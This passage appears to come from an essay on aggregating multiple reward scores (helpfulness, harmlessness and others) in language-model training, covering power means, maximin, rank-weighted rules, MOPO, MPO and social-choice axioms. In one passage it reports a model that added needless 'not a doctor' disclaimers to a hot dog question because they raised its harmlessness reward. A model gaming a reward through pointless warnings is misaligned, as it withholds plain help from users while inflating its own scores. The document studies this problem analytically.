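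The Pigou-Dalton principle restricts p. A small transfer from a high score to a low one changes the sum by the amount transferred times the difference between the slopes of g at the two scores. If p is below 1, g is steeper at the low score, so the transfer is an improvement. At p = 1 the transfer makes no difference, and above 1 it makes things worse. *Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning* (2024) notes exceptions near zero and at the minimum. For example, moving a point from the first score to the second in (9, 5, 1) gives (8, 6, 1), which has the same minimum.

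Some scores measure harm or error, so lower is better. Cousins (2021), in *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning*, calls the total to minimise "malfare" and derives power means with p of at least 1 for it. Minimising malfare isn't generally the same as reversing the scores so that higher is better and maximising a power mean of them. Suppose a developer measures how far each response falls short of 10 on each principle, which gives (1, 9) for A, (4.5, 7) for B and (6, 6) for C. Minimising the sum selects A, minimising the sum of squares selects B, and minimising the worst shortfall selects C.

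Malfare can be less sensitive to noise in the scores. If helpfulness is 9 and harmlessness rises from 0.01 to 0.02, the geometric mean rises from 0.30 to 0.42, even though the rise in harmlessness may be only an error in the reward model. The root mean square of the shortfalls changes by less than 0.01. Cousins shows that this stability makes malfare easier to estimate from a limited sample.

### Prioritarianism

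Prioritarianism is the moral view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. Its usual formula is the sum g(x₁) + … + g(xₙ), where g rises more slowly at higher scores. Power means with a finite p below 1 rank single outcomes as such a sum does, but a prioritarian can also choose a g that doesn't satisfy the fourth requirement above.

Prioritarians don't have to value equality for its own sake. Suppose a developer cuts A's helpfulness from 9 to 1 without making it safer, so that its helpfulness and safety scores are now equal. Someone who values equality in itself must see something good in the change, while a prioritarian sees only a loss. Philosophers call this problem for egalitarians the levelling-down objection. It seems even stronger for principles than for people, since an answer that is both useless and dangerous doesn't treat anyone more fairly.

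Wei (2026), in *Measure of Morality*, shows how informal judgements about equality can form a cycle. The outcome (6, 6) might seem better than (5, 9) because it is equal. Then (6, 7) is better than (6, 6), since one score is higher and neither is lower. But (5, 9) might seem better than (6, 7), because neither is equal and (5, 9) has the larger total. A prioritarian sum can't produce such a cycle, so anyone who adopts one must reject at least one of the three judgements. With equal weights, a power mean ranks (6, 6) above (5, 9) only if p is below about −2.9. A developer could use comparisons like this to find which p fits their judgements.

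### Maximin, leximin and lexicographic orderings

Maximin ignores every score except the lowest, so it treats (9, 4) and (4, 4) as equally good. As Mandal and Gan point out, this violates the strict Pareto condition. Leximin avoids this by breaking ties with the next-lowest score, and then the next if necessary, so it prefers (9, 4). For any particular pair of responses, an equal-weight power mean gives the same ranking as leximin once p is low enough, but no single p works for every pair.

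Leximin differs from a lexicographic ordering of principles, which puts one named principle first. Under "harmlessness first, then helpfulness", a useless refusal that scores 0 on helpfulness and 10 on harmlessness beats an answer that scores 8 on both. Leximin prefers the answer, because the refusal's lowest score is 0. Both rules would choose the answer over a response that scored 10 on helpfulness and 0 on harmlessness.

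The difference between leximin and a lexicographic ordering that puts harmlessness first is easy to miss among A, B and C, because harmlessness is never the higher score and both rules choose C. Leximin satisfies anonymity, which the lexicographic ordering deliberately violates. A developer who thinks that safety should always override usefulness wants the lexicographic ordering, because leximin would give the same priority to helpfulness whenever helpfulness was lower.

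Both rules also prevent some trades that most developers would accept. Compare C with a response that scores 9 on helpfulness and 3.99 on harmlessness. Maximin, leximin and a harmlessness-first ordering all select C, giving up 5 points of helpfulness for 0.01 of harmlessness. An equal-weight power mean ranks C higher only when p is below about −277. There may be a case for giving the lowest score this much priority if it belongs to a person in desperate need. But a difference of 0.01 is probably smaller than a reward model's error and may not affect anyone's safety.

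Noise causes more trouble for maximin as the number of principles grows, as it does with the vetoes under Nash welfare. Suppose a response deserves the same score on 89 principles, but a judge model makes independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1 point. The lowest score will be about 2.5 points too low on average. Maximin would then reward responses partly for not receiving a large negative error from the judge.

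### Weights by rank

The generalised Gini function is less extreme than maximin. It sorts the scores from lowest to highest and gives the largest weight to the lowest score, the next-largest to the second-lowest, and so on. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, both (9, 1) and (1, 9) get 3.4.

Siddique, Weng and Zimmer (2020), in *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning*, applied the generalised Gini function to deep reinforcement learning for systems that serve several users. They argued that a plain sum may sacrifice some users and that maximin, by focusing on one user, may be inefficient for the others. The generalised Gini function satisfies strict Pareto, anonymity and the transfer principle when its weights are positive and strictly decrease from the lowest score to the highest. It becomes the plain sum if the weights are equal and maximin if all the weight is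 on the lowest score, and it approaches leximin if each weight is vastly larger than the next.

We can also compute it by trying every assignment of the weights to the components and taking the lowest weighted sum. For A, putting 0.7 on helpfulness gives 6.6 and putting 0.7 on harmlessness gives 3.4, so the result is 3.4.

Rank weights don't help a developer who wants B. None of the three responses scores higher on harmlessness than on the other principle, so the rule acts like a weighted sum with fixed weights. A wins when the lower score has less than 62.5% of the weight, and C wins when it has more.

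The rule can also violate the third requirement above. Suppose the weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and two responses score (4, 7.5) and (5, 5) on helpfulness and harmlessness. If both score 10 on honesty, the rule ranks the first response higher, 5.65 to 5.5. If both score 0 on honesty, it ranks the second higher, 2 to 1.95. A prioritarian sum would rank the two responses the same way in both cases.

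On the other hand, the generalised Gini function works with negative scores, and adding the same constant to every score doesn't change its ranking. Like maximin, it still requires score levels to be comparable across principles. Its weights are assigned to ranks rather than to particular principles, so there is no direct way to make harmlessness more important than conciseness. This makes it better suited to citizens who should count equally than to principles that differ in importance.

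When a system acts over several steps, the best next action depends on the rewards so far, as it does under Nash welfare. Siddique and colleagues give an example with discounted rewards in which an agent that ignores past rewards abandons its original plan. Under their assumptions, this problem disappears for long-run average rewards, because the first few steps don't affect the average.

Siddique and colleagues adapted three deep reinforcement learning algorithms to maximise the generalised Gini function. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites later applications to traffic control and other problems. Mandal and Gan found that the function is also easier to learn than Nash welfare in an unknown environment. Their upper bound on the welfare lost during learning doesn't grow with the number of agents for either the generalised Gini function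 or maximin.

### Maximin under worst-case weights

Maximin is equivalent to a weighted sum if an adversary chooses the weights. A weighted average can't be below its lowest score, and the adversary can reach that minimum by putting all the weight on the lowest score.

If policies can be mixed, the result is the same even when the adversary chooses the weights before the developer chooses the policy. Suppose a system can give A or another response, E, which scores (2, 6). Giving A a third of the time yields expected scores of about (4.33, 4.33), and no other mixture has a higher minimum. If w is the weight on helpfulness, A has a weighted sum of 1 + 8w and E has 6 − 4w. The adversary minimizes the higher of these sums by choosing w = 5/12, where both are about 4.33.

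As in the earlier examples, such a tie doesn't determine how often to give A, and expected scores can be balanced even when no single answer is.

*MPO* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2025) uses this equivalence to train language models. It first trains a specialist model for each reward. The combined model makes each response's probability proportional to the product of the specialists' probabilities, each raised to the power of that specialist's weight, and an algorithm searches for the worst-case weights. The method avoids another round of reinforcement learning.

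MPO needs normalised rewards because, if one reward is always lower than the others, maximin maximises only that reward. MPO subtracts from each reward the highest value a specialist could reach on the same prompt, after the penalty for drift. It therefore maximises the lowest score relative to the specialists, which is the same as minimising the largest shortfall from them. This is a reasonable way to compare levels, but it doesn't show that a given shortfall in humour is as bad as the same shortfall in harmlessness.

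The main experiment trained a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 to be helpful, harmless and humorous. The table shows how often the judges, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, preferred each model to the starting model, excluding ties. Reward Soups is a simpler method that averages the specialist models with equal weights.

| Drift penalty | Method | Helpful | Harmless | Humorous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Reward Soups | 44.8% | 59.4% | 56.4% |
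| Weak | MPO | 46.3% | 53.1% | 54.1% |
| Strong | Reward Soups | 51.9% | 53.7% | 50.0% |
| Strong | MPO | 54.9% | 53.1% | 57.1% |

Under the weak penalty, MPO raised the lowest win rate by 1.5 points but lost 6.3 points on harmlessness and 2.3 on humour. A developer who cares most about harmlessness would probably prefer Reward Soups. Under the strong penalty, MPO was better on two objectives and only 0.6 points worse on the third, so maximin doesn't always require a large sacrifice.

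Another baseline used reinforcement learning to maximise the lowest reward directly. Its lowest win rates were 44.6% and 46.1%, both below those of Reward Soups. Maximising the lowest reward-model score thus didn't reliably raise the lowest win rate measured by the judges.

### The Inada reward transformation

The transformation that Maura-Rivero and colleagues applied to harmlessness is a prioritarian g with a separate penalty for very low scores. For a score r and a threshold τ, it is

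- ((r − τ + 1)^(1−γ) − 1) / (1 − γ) if r is above τ, or ln(r − τ + 1) when γ is 1;
- β(r − τ) if r is at or below τ.

The first line is a power function like those used in power means, with p = 1 − γ. A larger γ makes further gains above the threshold less valuable, and a larger β penalizes scores below it more heavily. The transformation is named after the Inada conditions in economics, under which each extra bit of a good adds less utility and the first bit is enormously valuable to someone who has none. The transformation lacks this last feature because its slope below the threshold is fixed at β, so enough helpfulness can make up for any harm.

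Maura-Rivero and colleagues chose τ = 0, γ = 1 and β = 2. With these values, raising harmlessness from −3 to 0 is worth 6 points of helpfulness, while raising it from 3 to 6 is worth only 0.56. They left helpfulness unchanged, so their rule prioritizes raising low scores only for harmlessness.

The win rates reported earlier and those in the next table exclude ties. The judge, a larger Gemma model, called 55% of the harmlessness comparisons ties. The model trained with the transformation won about 34% of all harmlessness comparisons against the model trained on the plain sum and lost about 11%. The table shows the win rates when Maura-Rivero and colleagues removed each part of the transformation.

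| Version | Harmlessness: wins | Harmlessness: ties | Helpfulness: wins | Helpfulness: ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full (β = 2, γ = 1) | 75% | 55% | 52% | 19% |
| No extra penalty (β = 1, γ = 1) | 88% | 82% | 7% | 45% |
| No flattening (β = 2, γ = 0) | 65% | 52% | 60% | 16% |

The flattening may not have helped. If we count each tie as half a win, the full version scores 61% on harmlessness and 52% on helpfulness, while the version without flattening scores 57% and 59%, for a slightly higher average.

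The model trained without the extra penalty avoided answering questions and became much less helpful, which is harder to explain. Its harmlessness reward is never steeper than in the plain sum and is flatter above zero, so helpfulness should have had more influence. The result looks more like a training failure than a consequence of how the rule ranks responses.

Their full results also contain an accidental control. When γ = 0 and β = 1, the formula reduces to r − τ, which only adds a constant to the reward and so can't change which policy is best. Yet a model trained with 3 points added to every helpfulness score matched the main result's win rates of 75% on harmlessness and 52% on helpfulness, with tie rates of 61% and 26%. Other constants gave win rates of 47% to 67% on harmlessness and 51% to 67% on helpfulness. Some settings also had the opposite of the intended effect. Without flattening,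 for example, raising the penalty β from 2 to 3 cut the harmlessness win rate from 65% to 25%.

These results make the experiment weak evidence even against the equal-weight sum. The reported standard errors, about one percentage point, seem to reflect the number of comparisons rather than the variation between training runs. Several training runs for each setting would show whether the transformation helps.

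The sample answers suggest one way it could help. The model trained on the plain sum answered a question about hot dog toppings with a disclaimer that it was not a doctor, apparently because such disclaimers raised its harmlessness score. Flattening that score would reduce the reward for adding them. But the models were small, and the prompts for reinforcement learning came only from the helpfulness data. Maura-Rivero and colleagues acknowledge that the results may not hold for larger models.

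### Power means in language-model training

Xiong and Singh (2025), in *Projection Optimization*, train language models on a power mean of expected scores by solving a series of weighted sums. Their method, MOPO, works as follows:

1. Define a target set that contains every list of expected scores whose power mean is at least some number c.
2. Measure the current model's expected scores, after the penalty for drift, and find the nearest point in the target set.
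3. Take the direction from the current scores to that point and use it as the weights of a weighted sum.
4. Find the best policy for those weights, then repeat from step 2.

For example, suppose the target is at least 4 on both helpfulness and harmlessness, and the model currently scores 2 and 1. The nearest point in the target set is (4, 4), so the model falls short by 2 points on helpfulness and 3 on harmlessness, and the next weights are 0.4 and 0.6.

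In the experiments, they trained specialist versions of LLaMA2-7B and combined them without further training, averaging the weights over seven rounds. The result is therefore a policy for an ordinary weighted sum, and the power mean is used only to choose the weights. This fits the earlier result that, when policies can be mixed, any Pareto-optimal policy maximises some weighted sum.

With p = 0.5 and equal importance for helpfulness and harmlessness, MOPO's distance from the target was 0.015, compared with 0.103 for combining the specialists in the same way but with fixed equal weights. For harmlessness and humour, the distances were nearly the same, at 0.720 and 0.723. The comparison also favours MOPO because it measures distance from the target that MOPO is designed to reach.

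Training directly on the power mean of each response's scores did much worse, with a distance of 1.314 in the first case. Power means need non-negative scores, so Xiong and Singh replaced negative rewards with zero. They suggest that this caused the failure, because raising a score from −3 to −1 then leaves the power mean unchanged. A different zero point might have avoided the problem.

The MOPO paper also compares MOPO with an existing maximin method, which maximises the lowest reward. For harmlessness and humour, MOPO scored (1.097, 1.297) and the maximin method scored (1.530, 1.146). MOPO's minimum was lower, although the paper describes MOPO's performance as better. For harmlessness and helpfulness, MOPO had the higher minimum, 0.034 against −0.135.

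Some developers use a related rule, Tchebycheff scalarization, which Lu and Jiang list among the methods for aligning language models. It minimises the largest weighted shortfall from an ideal score. *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (2026) uses a smooth version that approaches the worst-case rule as its parameter μ falls to zero and a weighted sum as μ grows. With equal weights and an ideal score of 10, the smooth version selects A when μ is 5, B when μ is 2 and C when μ is 1.

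The weights still matter in the worst-case limit, unlike in a power mean. If harmlessness has a weight of 0.8 and conciseness 0.2, a harmlessness score of 7 gives a weighted shortfall of 2.4, while a conciseness score of 1 gives only 1.8. The rule therefore gives priority to improving harmlessness, even though conciseness scores much lower. A developer who wants to protect principles from very low scores, but doesn't consider them equally important, has good reason to prefer this rule to plain maximin.

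## Principles in place of persons: which axioms still hold

Economists devised the axioms behind weighted sums, Nash welfare and maximin for combining people's utilities. Some of these axioms become more plausible when applied to principles, but others lose their original justification. A developer who relies on a theorem based on these axioms therefore has to check each axiom it uses.

### Preferences between lotteries

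Harsanyi's theorem requires each component to have VNM preferences between lotteries. For Ann, this means her preferences must be consistent. She can say which gambles she would accept, and she bears the risk, but honesty has no preferences and bears no risks. A score measures how honest one answer is, but it doesn't settle whether one serious lie in a hundred answers is worse than a slight exaggeration in all of them.

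Decision analysts faced the same problem in the 1970s, when they scored projects on several attributes, such as cost and environmental damage. Keeney's *Preference Models of Environmental Impact* (1976) compares a plan that kills half the fish in a stream with one that is equally likely to kill all of them or none. The expected losses are the same, but he thinks most people would prefer the certain loss of half. This preference comes from the decision maker and can't be derived from the number of dead fish. In Keeney's theory, an attribute's utility function describes how the decision maker ranks lotteries in which only that attribute varies.

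An attribute can have a single utility function only if the evaluator's ranking of gambles over it stays the same whatever the levels of the other attributes, a condition called utility independence. This condition can fail when the attributes are principles such as harmlessness. Suppose an evaluator compares a policy whose answers all carry a modest risk with one that occasionally gives a very dangerous answer. If the answers are otherwise useless, few people will share them, and the evaluator might be indifferent between the two policies. If the answers are useful enough to spread widely, the evaluator might strongly prefer the policy with the modest risk, and no single utility function for harmlessness fits both judgements.

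The best reply is that developers can test for utility independence, and that it sometimes holds. Keeney (1975), in *Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, describes interviewing the nurse who ordered blood for a hospital in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The two attributes were shortages of blood and blood that went out of date. Her preferences passed the tests, and the function he fitted seemed to represent them reasonably well.

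Harsanyi also assumes that the aggregate preferences satisfy the VNM axioms. This premise is easier to defend for principles than for persons. Diamond rejected it because a person can have a claim to a fair chance, which a principle does not have.

### Pareto for single answers

When the components are persons, the Pareto principle is easy to defend, because nobody can object to a change that makes someone better off and nobody worse off. Principles can't object, so Hedden and Muñoz (2023), in *Dimensions of value*, need a different defence. They define a dimension of value as a genuine and distinct respect in which things can be good or bad, to which overall value responds. Given this definition, improving something on one dimension without changing the others must make it better overall.

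The philosopher Ruth Chang objects to the Pareto principle because she thinks extra pleasure can make a life worse by unbalancing it, even if nothing else changes. Hedden and Muñoz give the original life scores of (50, 50) for pleasure and meaning, and the more pleasant life (100, 50). They reply that if imbalance makes a life worse, then balance is a third dimension. They score it as minus twice the gap between the other two, which gives (50, 50, 0) and (100, 50, −100). The more pleasant life is now worse on one dimension, so the Pareto principle no longer favours it. Alternatively, balance might matter only because each dimension adds less value as it rises. If we add square roots, for example, (49, 49) beats (100, 0) by 14 to 10, but raising either score is still an improvement.

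They treat scores that can be too high in a similar way. Too much willingness to take risks is recklessness, so the dimension of virtue is how close that willingness is to the right amount. Developers can use the same test on reward models. If a harmlessness score rises with each pointless warning in an answer, it isn't measuring a dimension of value, and the developer should fix the score before blaming the Pareto principle.

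If the scores are well chosen, the Pareto principle is at least as secure for principles as for persons when applied to single answers. But Harsanyi's version applies to lotteries, and the definition of a dimension doesn't automatically extend to them, because a policy's average harmlessness is not a respect in which any of its answers is good or bad.

### The correlation test

Of the two policies from an earlier section, the matched policy gives answers that score (10, 10) half the time and (0, 0) otherwise, while the split policy's answers score (10, 0) half the time and (0, 10) otherwise. On each principle alone, both policies score 10 half the time and 0 otherwise, so Pareto indifference requires the aggregate to rank them equally.

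Gustafsson and Kowalczyk use the same step in their proof about Ann and Bob, where it is more plausible. If only the two people's interests count, it is hard to see what could make one lottery better than the other. Some philosophers still reject the step. They accept Pareto when outcomes are certain but not when they are risky, often because they care about how equal the final outcomes are.

When the scores represent principles rather than persons, a designer can reject indifference between the matched and split policies without caring about equality. Both scores describe one answer, which one user reads. Half of the matched policy's answers are both useful and safe, while none of the split policy's are. A designer might instead prefer the split policy if the scores measured two safeguards, either of which could prevent an accident by itself. The split policy would always have one working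 safeguard, while the matched policy would have none half the time.

The table shows how several rules value the two policies when a developer applies the rule to each answer and then averages.

| Rule | Matched policy | Split policy |
|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight sum | 10 | 10 |
| Sum of square roots | 3.16 | 3.16 |
| Geometric mean | 5 | 0 |
| Minimum | 5 | 0 |

The second row shows that making each score concave doesn't solve the problem. A sum of transformed scores favours balanced answers over unbalanced ones, but it can't distinguish these policies, because each score contributes separately. The same is true of the sums of transformed rewards used by Maura-Rivero and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues.

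A defender of Pareto indifference might reply that answers scoring (10, 10) may not exist. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk can assume that any outcome for Ann can occur together with any outcome for Bob, because ethics may consider situations that are merely logically possible. But some combinations of principles are contradictory, since a completely honest answer can't tell a comforting lie. The test doesn't need perfect scores, though, because a coin toss between (6, 6) and (2, 2) and one between (6, 2) and (2, 6) raise the same question.

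### Additive independence

The decision theorists Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa call the condition behind this test additive independence. It holds if preferences between lotteries depend only on the probabilities of each attribute's levels, not on which levels occur together. For an agent with VNM preferences, it holds exactly when the utility function is a sum of functions, one for each attribute.

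With two principles, the proof takes one step. Let u be the designer's utility for an answer, with u(0, 0) = 0. A coin toss between (x, y) and (0, 0) gives the same odds on each principle as a toss between (x, 0) and (0, y). If the designer is indifferent between the tosses, their expected utilities are equal, so

u(x, y) = u(x, 0) + u(0, y).

Pareto indifference is more demanding than additive independence because it also requires indifference between lotteries with different odds but the same expected scores. A designer could therefore accept additive independence and reject Pareto indifference, for instance by adding the square roots of the scores. A designer who prefers the matched policy to the split one has to reject both.

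Utility independence leaves room for that preference. Keeney reports that if each of two attributes is utility independent of the other, the utility function is either additive or multiplicative. With each principle's utility scaled from 0 to 1, both cases fit the formula

u = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + (1 − k₁ − k₂)u₁u₂.

k₁ is the value of an answer that is as good as possible on the first principle and as bad as possible on the second, and k₂ is the value of the reverse. If 10 is the best score on each principle and 0 the worst, the matched policy is worth 0.5 and the split policy is worth (k₁ + k₂)/2. The designer is indifferent between the two policies only if k₁ + k₂ = 1, in which case the last term disappears and u is a weighted sum.

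Suppose the designer thinks that a perfectly helpful answer is worth only 0.1 if it is as dangerous as possible, and that a perfectly safe answer is worth only 0.1 if it is useless. The split policy is then worth 0.1. Dividing the scores of the three responses about medicines by 10 and applying the formula gives 0.172 for A, 0.217 for B and 0.208 for C, so B scores highest. If these two values, k₁ and k₂, are equal, B scores highest when they are below 0.25 and A does when they are above it. OpenAI's reward for GPT-5, which multiplied helpfulness by safety, is the extreme case where both are 0.

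These two questions about extreme answers are easier to ask than a long series about lotteries, but their number can grow quickly as principles are added. In a study Keeney describes, Yntema and Klem asked twenty US Air Force pilots to judge the safety of landings that differed in cloud height, visibility and remaining fuel. They allowed for interactions among all three, which required eight constants for each pilot. They compared the resulting functions with the pilots' choices between 40 pairs of landings and found the match satisfactory. The same approach would need 1,024 constants for ten principles.

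Keeney considers the additive and multiplicative forms the practical ones for four or more attributes, and thinks they may be good approximations even when their conditions don't hold exactly. This is the best practical defence of a weighted sum of principles. On this view, the sum is an approximation that developers should test, and the matched and split policies are an obvious first test.

### The additive fallacy

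Moral philosophers have debated the same assumption without using lotteries. James Rachels compared two men who each set out to drown a cousin. One drowns him, while the other finds his cousin already drowning and lets him die. Neither man seems morally worse, and Rachels inferred that the difference between killing and letting die doesn't matter in euthanasia either. Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, objected that such arguments rest on an unstated assumption that value is additive. If a factor's effect can depend on which other factors are present, a factor that makes no difference in one pair of cases can still matter in another.

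A developer can commit this fallacy by estimating the weight on helpfulness from harmless requests and applying it to dangerous ones. More detail about medicines improves an answer to a worried parent but worsens an answer to a poisoner. *The Significance of Value Additivity* (Brown 2020) discusses a similar view, inspired by Kant, that happiness makes things better when the happy person is virtuous and worse when they are vicious.

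Brown argues that even this view is compatible with additivity. Many apparent counterexamples count something twice because the parts being added overlap. If we choose parts that don't overlap, a sum can reproduce almost any set of values for the wholes. The table applies Brown's method to four kinds of answer, with values that follow the Kantian pattern.

| Kind of answer | Value | Value of not being this kind |
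|---|---|---|
| Helpful and harmless | 10 | −5 |
| Useless and harmless | 4 | 1 |
| Useless and harmful | 1 | 4 |
| Helpful and harmful | 0 | 5 |

No weighted sum of helpfulness and harmlessness gives the values in the middle column, because helpfulness adds 6 to the value of a harmless answer and subtracts 1 from the value of a harmful one. But each answer's value is the sum of the values of not being each of the other three kinds of answer. For the helpful and harmless answer, that sum is 1 + 4 + 5 = 10.

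This sum is correct but gives a developer no information about how to value the four kinds of answer. Brown concludes that additivity is a significant claim only when some of the parts could exist by themselves, as a bicycle's pedal could. People meet this condition because Ann could exist without Bob. But an answer's harmlessness can't exist without the answer, which also has some level of helpfulness. By this standard, adding up people's welfare is a significant claim, while adding up principles may commit a developer to very little, at least if the developer is free to redefine the scores.

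Hedden and Muñoz's treatment of balance is one way to redefine them. Suppose a developer adds a third score, the negative of the squared gap between helpfulness and harmlessness, and gives it a weight of 0.05 while the other two have weights of 1. The totals are then 6.8 for A, 8.19 for B and 8 for C, so a weighted sum selects B. Pareto indifference also no longer applies to the matched and split policies, because the new score averages 0 under the matched policy and −100 under the split one. Harsanyi ruled out this kind of repair for persons when he rejected interests that belong to no individual.

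Once a developer has trained two separate reward models, each answer's two scores are fixed, and a weighted sum of them restricts which answers can score highest. The developer can legitimately add an interaction score, but has to choose it using judgements about whole answers, which Harsanyi's theorem does not supply.

Wolfgang Schwarz defends additive value differently. He starts from things people desire for their own sake, such as freedom from pain, and holds that a thing's total goodness is the sum of the goodness of its features. On this view, interactions between helpfulness and harmlessness might only show that neither is valuable for its own sake. The values of hours saved and injuries avoided could still be additive even if the helpfulness and harmlessness scores are not. But it is unclear whether value is additive at any level, since the parts of a good life may interact too.

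### Anonymity and the separateness of persons

Anonymity means that no one counts for more because of who they are. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk show that, together with Harsanyi's other premises, it lets us use the same utility function for everyone. Applied to principles, it means that an answer with 9 for honesty and 1 for conciseness is exactly as good as one with 1 for honesty and 9 for conciseness, which few developers would accept. Giving conciseness a tenth of the weight of honesty also wrongs no one in itself, although a badly chosen weight may lead to answers that harm people.

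The result of weighting principles equally depends on the units of the scores and, as shown below, on how many principles the developer writes down. The best case for anonymity among principles is that equal weights may seem a reasonable default for someone with no idea which principle matters more, but that ignorance doesn't determine which weights count as equal.

The usual moral argument for concave rules also depends on the components being persons. John Rawls objected that utilitarians treat society as if it were one person, whose gain at one time can make up for a loss at another. If Ann loses so that Bob can gain more, Bob's gain doesn't compensate Ann. But when an answer gives up some conciseness for honesty, the same reader gets both the loss and the gain. The argument therefore doesn't justify special protection for low scores on a principle, and a developer who wants a concave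 rule needs another reason for it.

Complementarity is one such ground, and the matched and split policies show how it works. It supports a product or a similar function, but supports maximin only when an answer is exactly as good as its weakest feature.

Diminishing value also justifies a concave function for helpfulness, because further detail adds little once an answer gives a parent everything they need. The same reasoning doesn't necessarily apply to harmlessness. If the harmlessness score measures expected injuries, the hundredth injury is as bad as the first, so the function should be a straight line. Prioritarian sums and power means use the same curve for every component, which is hard to justify when the components are different in kind.

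A concave rule can also protect against faulty scores. Suppose that a helpfulness score of 9 is accurate half the time and otherwise belongs to an answer that deserves a 3. The expected helpfulness of A is then 6, so its equal-weight sum falls from 10 to 7. If the scores of B and C are reliable, B now has the highest sum, at 8.5. This argument requires extreme scores to be less trustworthy than moderate ones. If the true scores and the errors are independent and normally distributed, the best correction is to shrink every score by the same proportion towards the average, and a weighted sum with adjusted weights is still right. Extreme scores probably are less trustworthy in practice, because training favours answers that the reward model overrates. But the right amount of concavity then depends on the reward model's errors and should decrease as they do.

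### Counting a principle twice

Theorems about social welfare usually take the list of persons as given. If two citizens have identical interests, each still counts, and a rule that merged them would wrong someone. But the number of principles depends on who drafted them. Suppose a constitution has one principle against causing harm and another against giving dangerous information, and the two always receive the same score. The table shows the response each rule selects, followed by the values for A, B and C.

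| Rule | Harmlessness counted once | Harmlessness counted twice |
|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight sum | A (10, 8.5, 8) | C (11, 11.5, 12) |
| Product | B (9, 16.5, 16) | C (9, 49.5, 64) |
| Minimum | C (1, 3, 4) | C (1, 3, 4) |

Under Nash welfare, doubling every harmlessness score leaves the choice unchanged, but counting harmlessness twice can change it. Duplicating a principle has no effect under maximin, because the copy doesn't change the lowest score, but it can reverse a ranking under leximin. Suppose one response scores 1 on helpfulness and 5 on harmlessness, and another scores 3 and 1. Leximin ranks the first higher, since their lowest scores are equal and 5 is higher than 3. If helpfulness counts twice, the sorted scores become (1, 1, 5) and (1, 3, 3), and leximin ranks the second higher because its second-lowest score is 3 rather than 1.

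Halpern and colleagues discuss a related weakness of reward models. A language model may phrase the same answer in many ways, and adding near-copies of a response to the training comparisons can change the rewards of other responses. They describe a requirement that near-copies receive almost the same reward and have almost no effect on unrelated responses. A similar requirement makes sense for principles, but applying it to citizens who happen to agree would be unacceptable.

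A developer who notices a duplicate can restore the original ranking by dividing its weight, or its exponent in a product, between the copies. Noticing duplicates is harder, because distinct scores can also be highly correlated. For example, good answers may tend to be both honest and helpful. Hedden and Muñoz suggest that two dimensions are distinct if someone can regret part of a choice even though the option they chose was no worse overall. A user might accept a blunt answer because it is honest and still regret its unkindness, so honesty and kindness are distinct. It is difficult to imagine accepting more harm to avoid dangerous information about the same harm, so those two dimensions may be duplicates.

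### Principles as voters

Social choice theorists have long asked whether one person's criteria can be treated like voters. Arrow asked which procedures can turn people's rankings of alternatives into one collective ranking, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) explains. The economist Kenneth May applied this approach to individual choice in 1954, with criteria in place of people, and Arrow and Hervé Raynaud wrote a book on decisions with many criteria in 1986. In 2011 the philosopher Samir Okasha extended the approach to science. Thomas Kuhn had said that scientists choose between theories using criteria such as accuracy, simplicity and fruitfulness. Okasha argued that if each criterion only ranks the theories, Arrow's theorem implies that no acceptable rule can combine the rankings.

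Majority voting can rank three answers in a cycle, as in the earlier example with helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. *Sources of transitivity* (2022) argues that such cycles can arise whenever something has several dimensions that combine non-additively, even if values don't change with the context. Duplicate principles are a problem for majority voting too. If harmlessness counts twice and helpfulness once, harmlessness wins every vote, however little safety is at stake.

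Some of Arrow's conditions are harder to justify when the voters are principles. He ruled out dictatorship, in which one voter's strict preferences always prevail. A dictator among citizens is unjust, but a principle that always prevails has lexicographic priority, which many developers would accept for preventing mass casualties. One reply to Okasha proposed fruitfulness as an acceptable dictator in choosing between scientific theories.

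Arrow also required the rule to work for every possible combination of rankings. People could have had almost any preferences over A, B and C, but harmlessness can rank them in only one way, because how harmless each answer is is fixed. This makes the requirement less compelling for a choice between a few scientific theories. It gives a developer much less reason to drop the requirement, because a language model receives so many different prompts that almost every pattern of conflict between principles will occur.

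The more promising escape, which Okasha also considered, is to use richer information than rankings. Reward scores provide this if their units are comparable. Hedden and Nebel's *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types* uses social choice theory to study how dimensions combine, and focuses on the further difficulty that the dimensions may have different types of scale. A constitution could easily mix a pass-or-fail rule about weapons, a Bradley-Terry score for helpfulness and a word count. An economist can avoid this problem by assuming that everyone's welfare has the same type of scale, but a developer usually can't.

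Hedden and Muñoz also adopt the working hypothesis that the scores on all relevant dimensions determine which option is better overall. One counterexample might be that simplicity matters more in physics than in ecology, so the same scores could produce different rankings of theories in the two fields. Harmlessness likewise seems to matter more for questions about medicines than for requests for poems. Hedden and Muñoz would look for deeper dimensions before allowing the weights to vary. A developer could do this by replacing a general rating of harmlessness with an estimate of expected injuries. The differences between poems would then be close to zero, so a single weight might fit both kinds of request.

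### Incommensurable principles

The VNM axioms require an agent to be able to compare any two options. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, object that representing human values with a single number neglects the possibility that some values are incommensurable. Two options are incommensurable if neither is better than the other and they aren't equally good.

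A small improvement can distinguish being unable to rank two options from judging them equally good. If A and C were equally good, raising A's helpfulness from 9 to 9.1 would make it better than C. Someone who still can't rank them after the improvement doesn't regard them as equal. A weighted sum can't represent this attitude, because the slightest improvement breaks a tie.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest utilities that consist of several numbers or a range. One way to do this is to allow a range of weights and rank one response above another only if its sum is higher at every weight in the range. Suppose the weight on harmlessness can be anywhere between 50% and 70%. Then neither A nor C ranks above the other, even after A's small improvement. B doesn't rank below either, so a developer who compares only these three responses could permit B. But the policy that gives A 32% of the time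 and C otherwise has higher expected scores than B on both principles, so its expected sum is higher at every weight.

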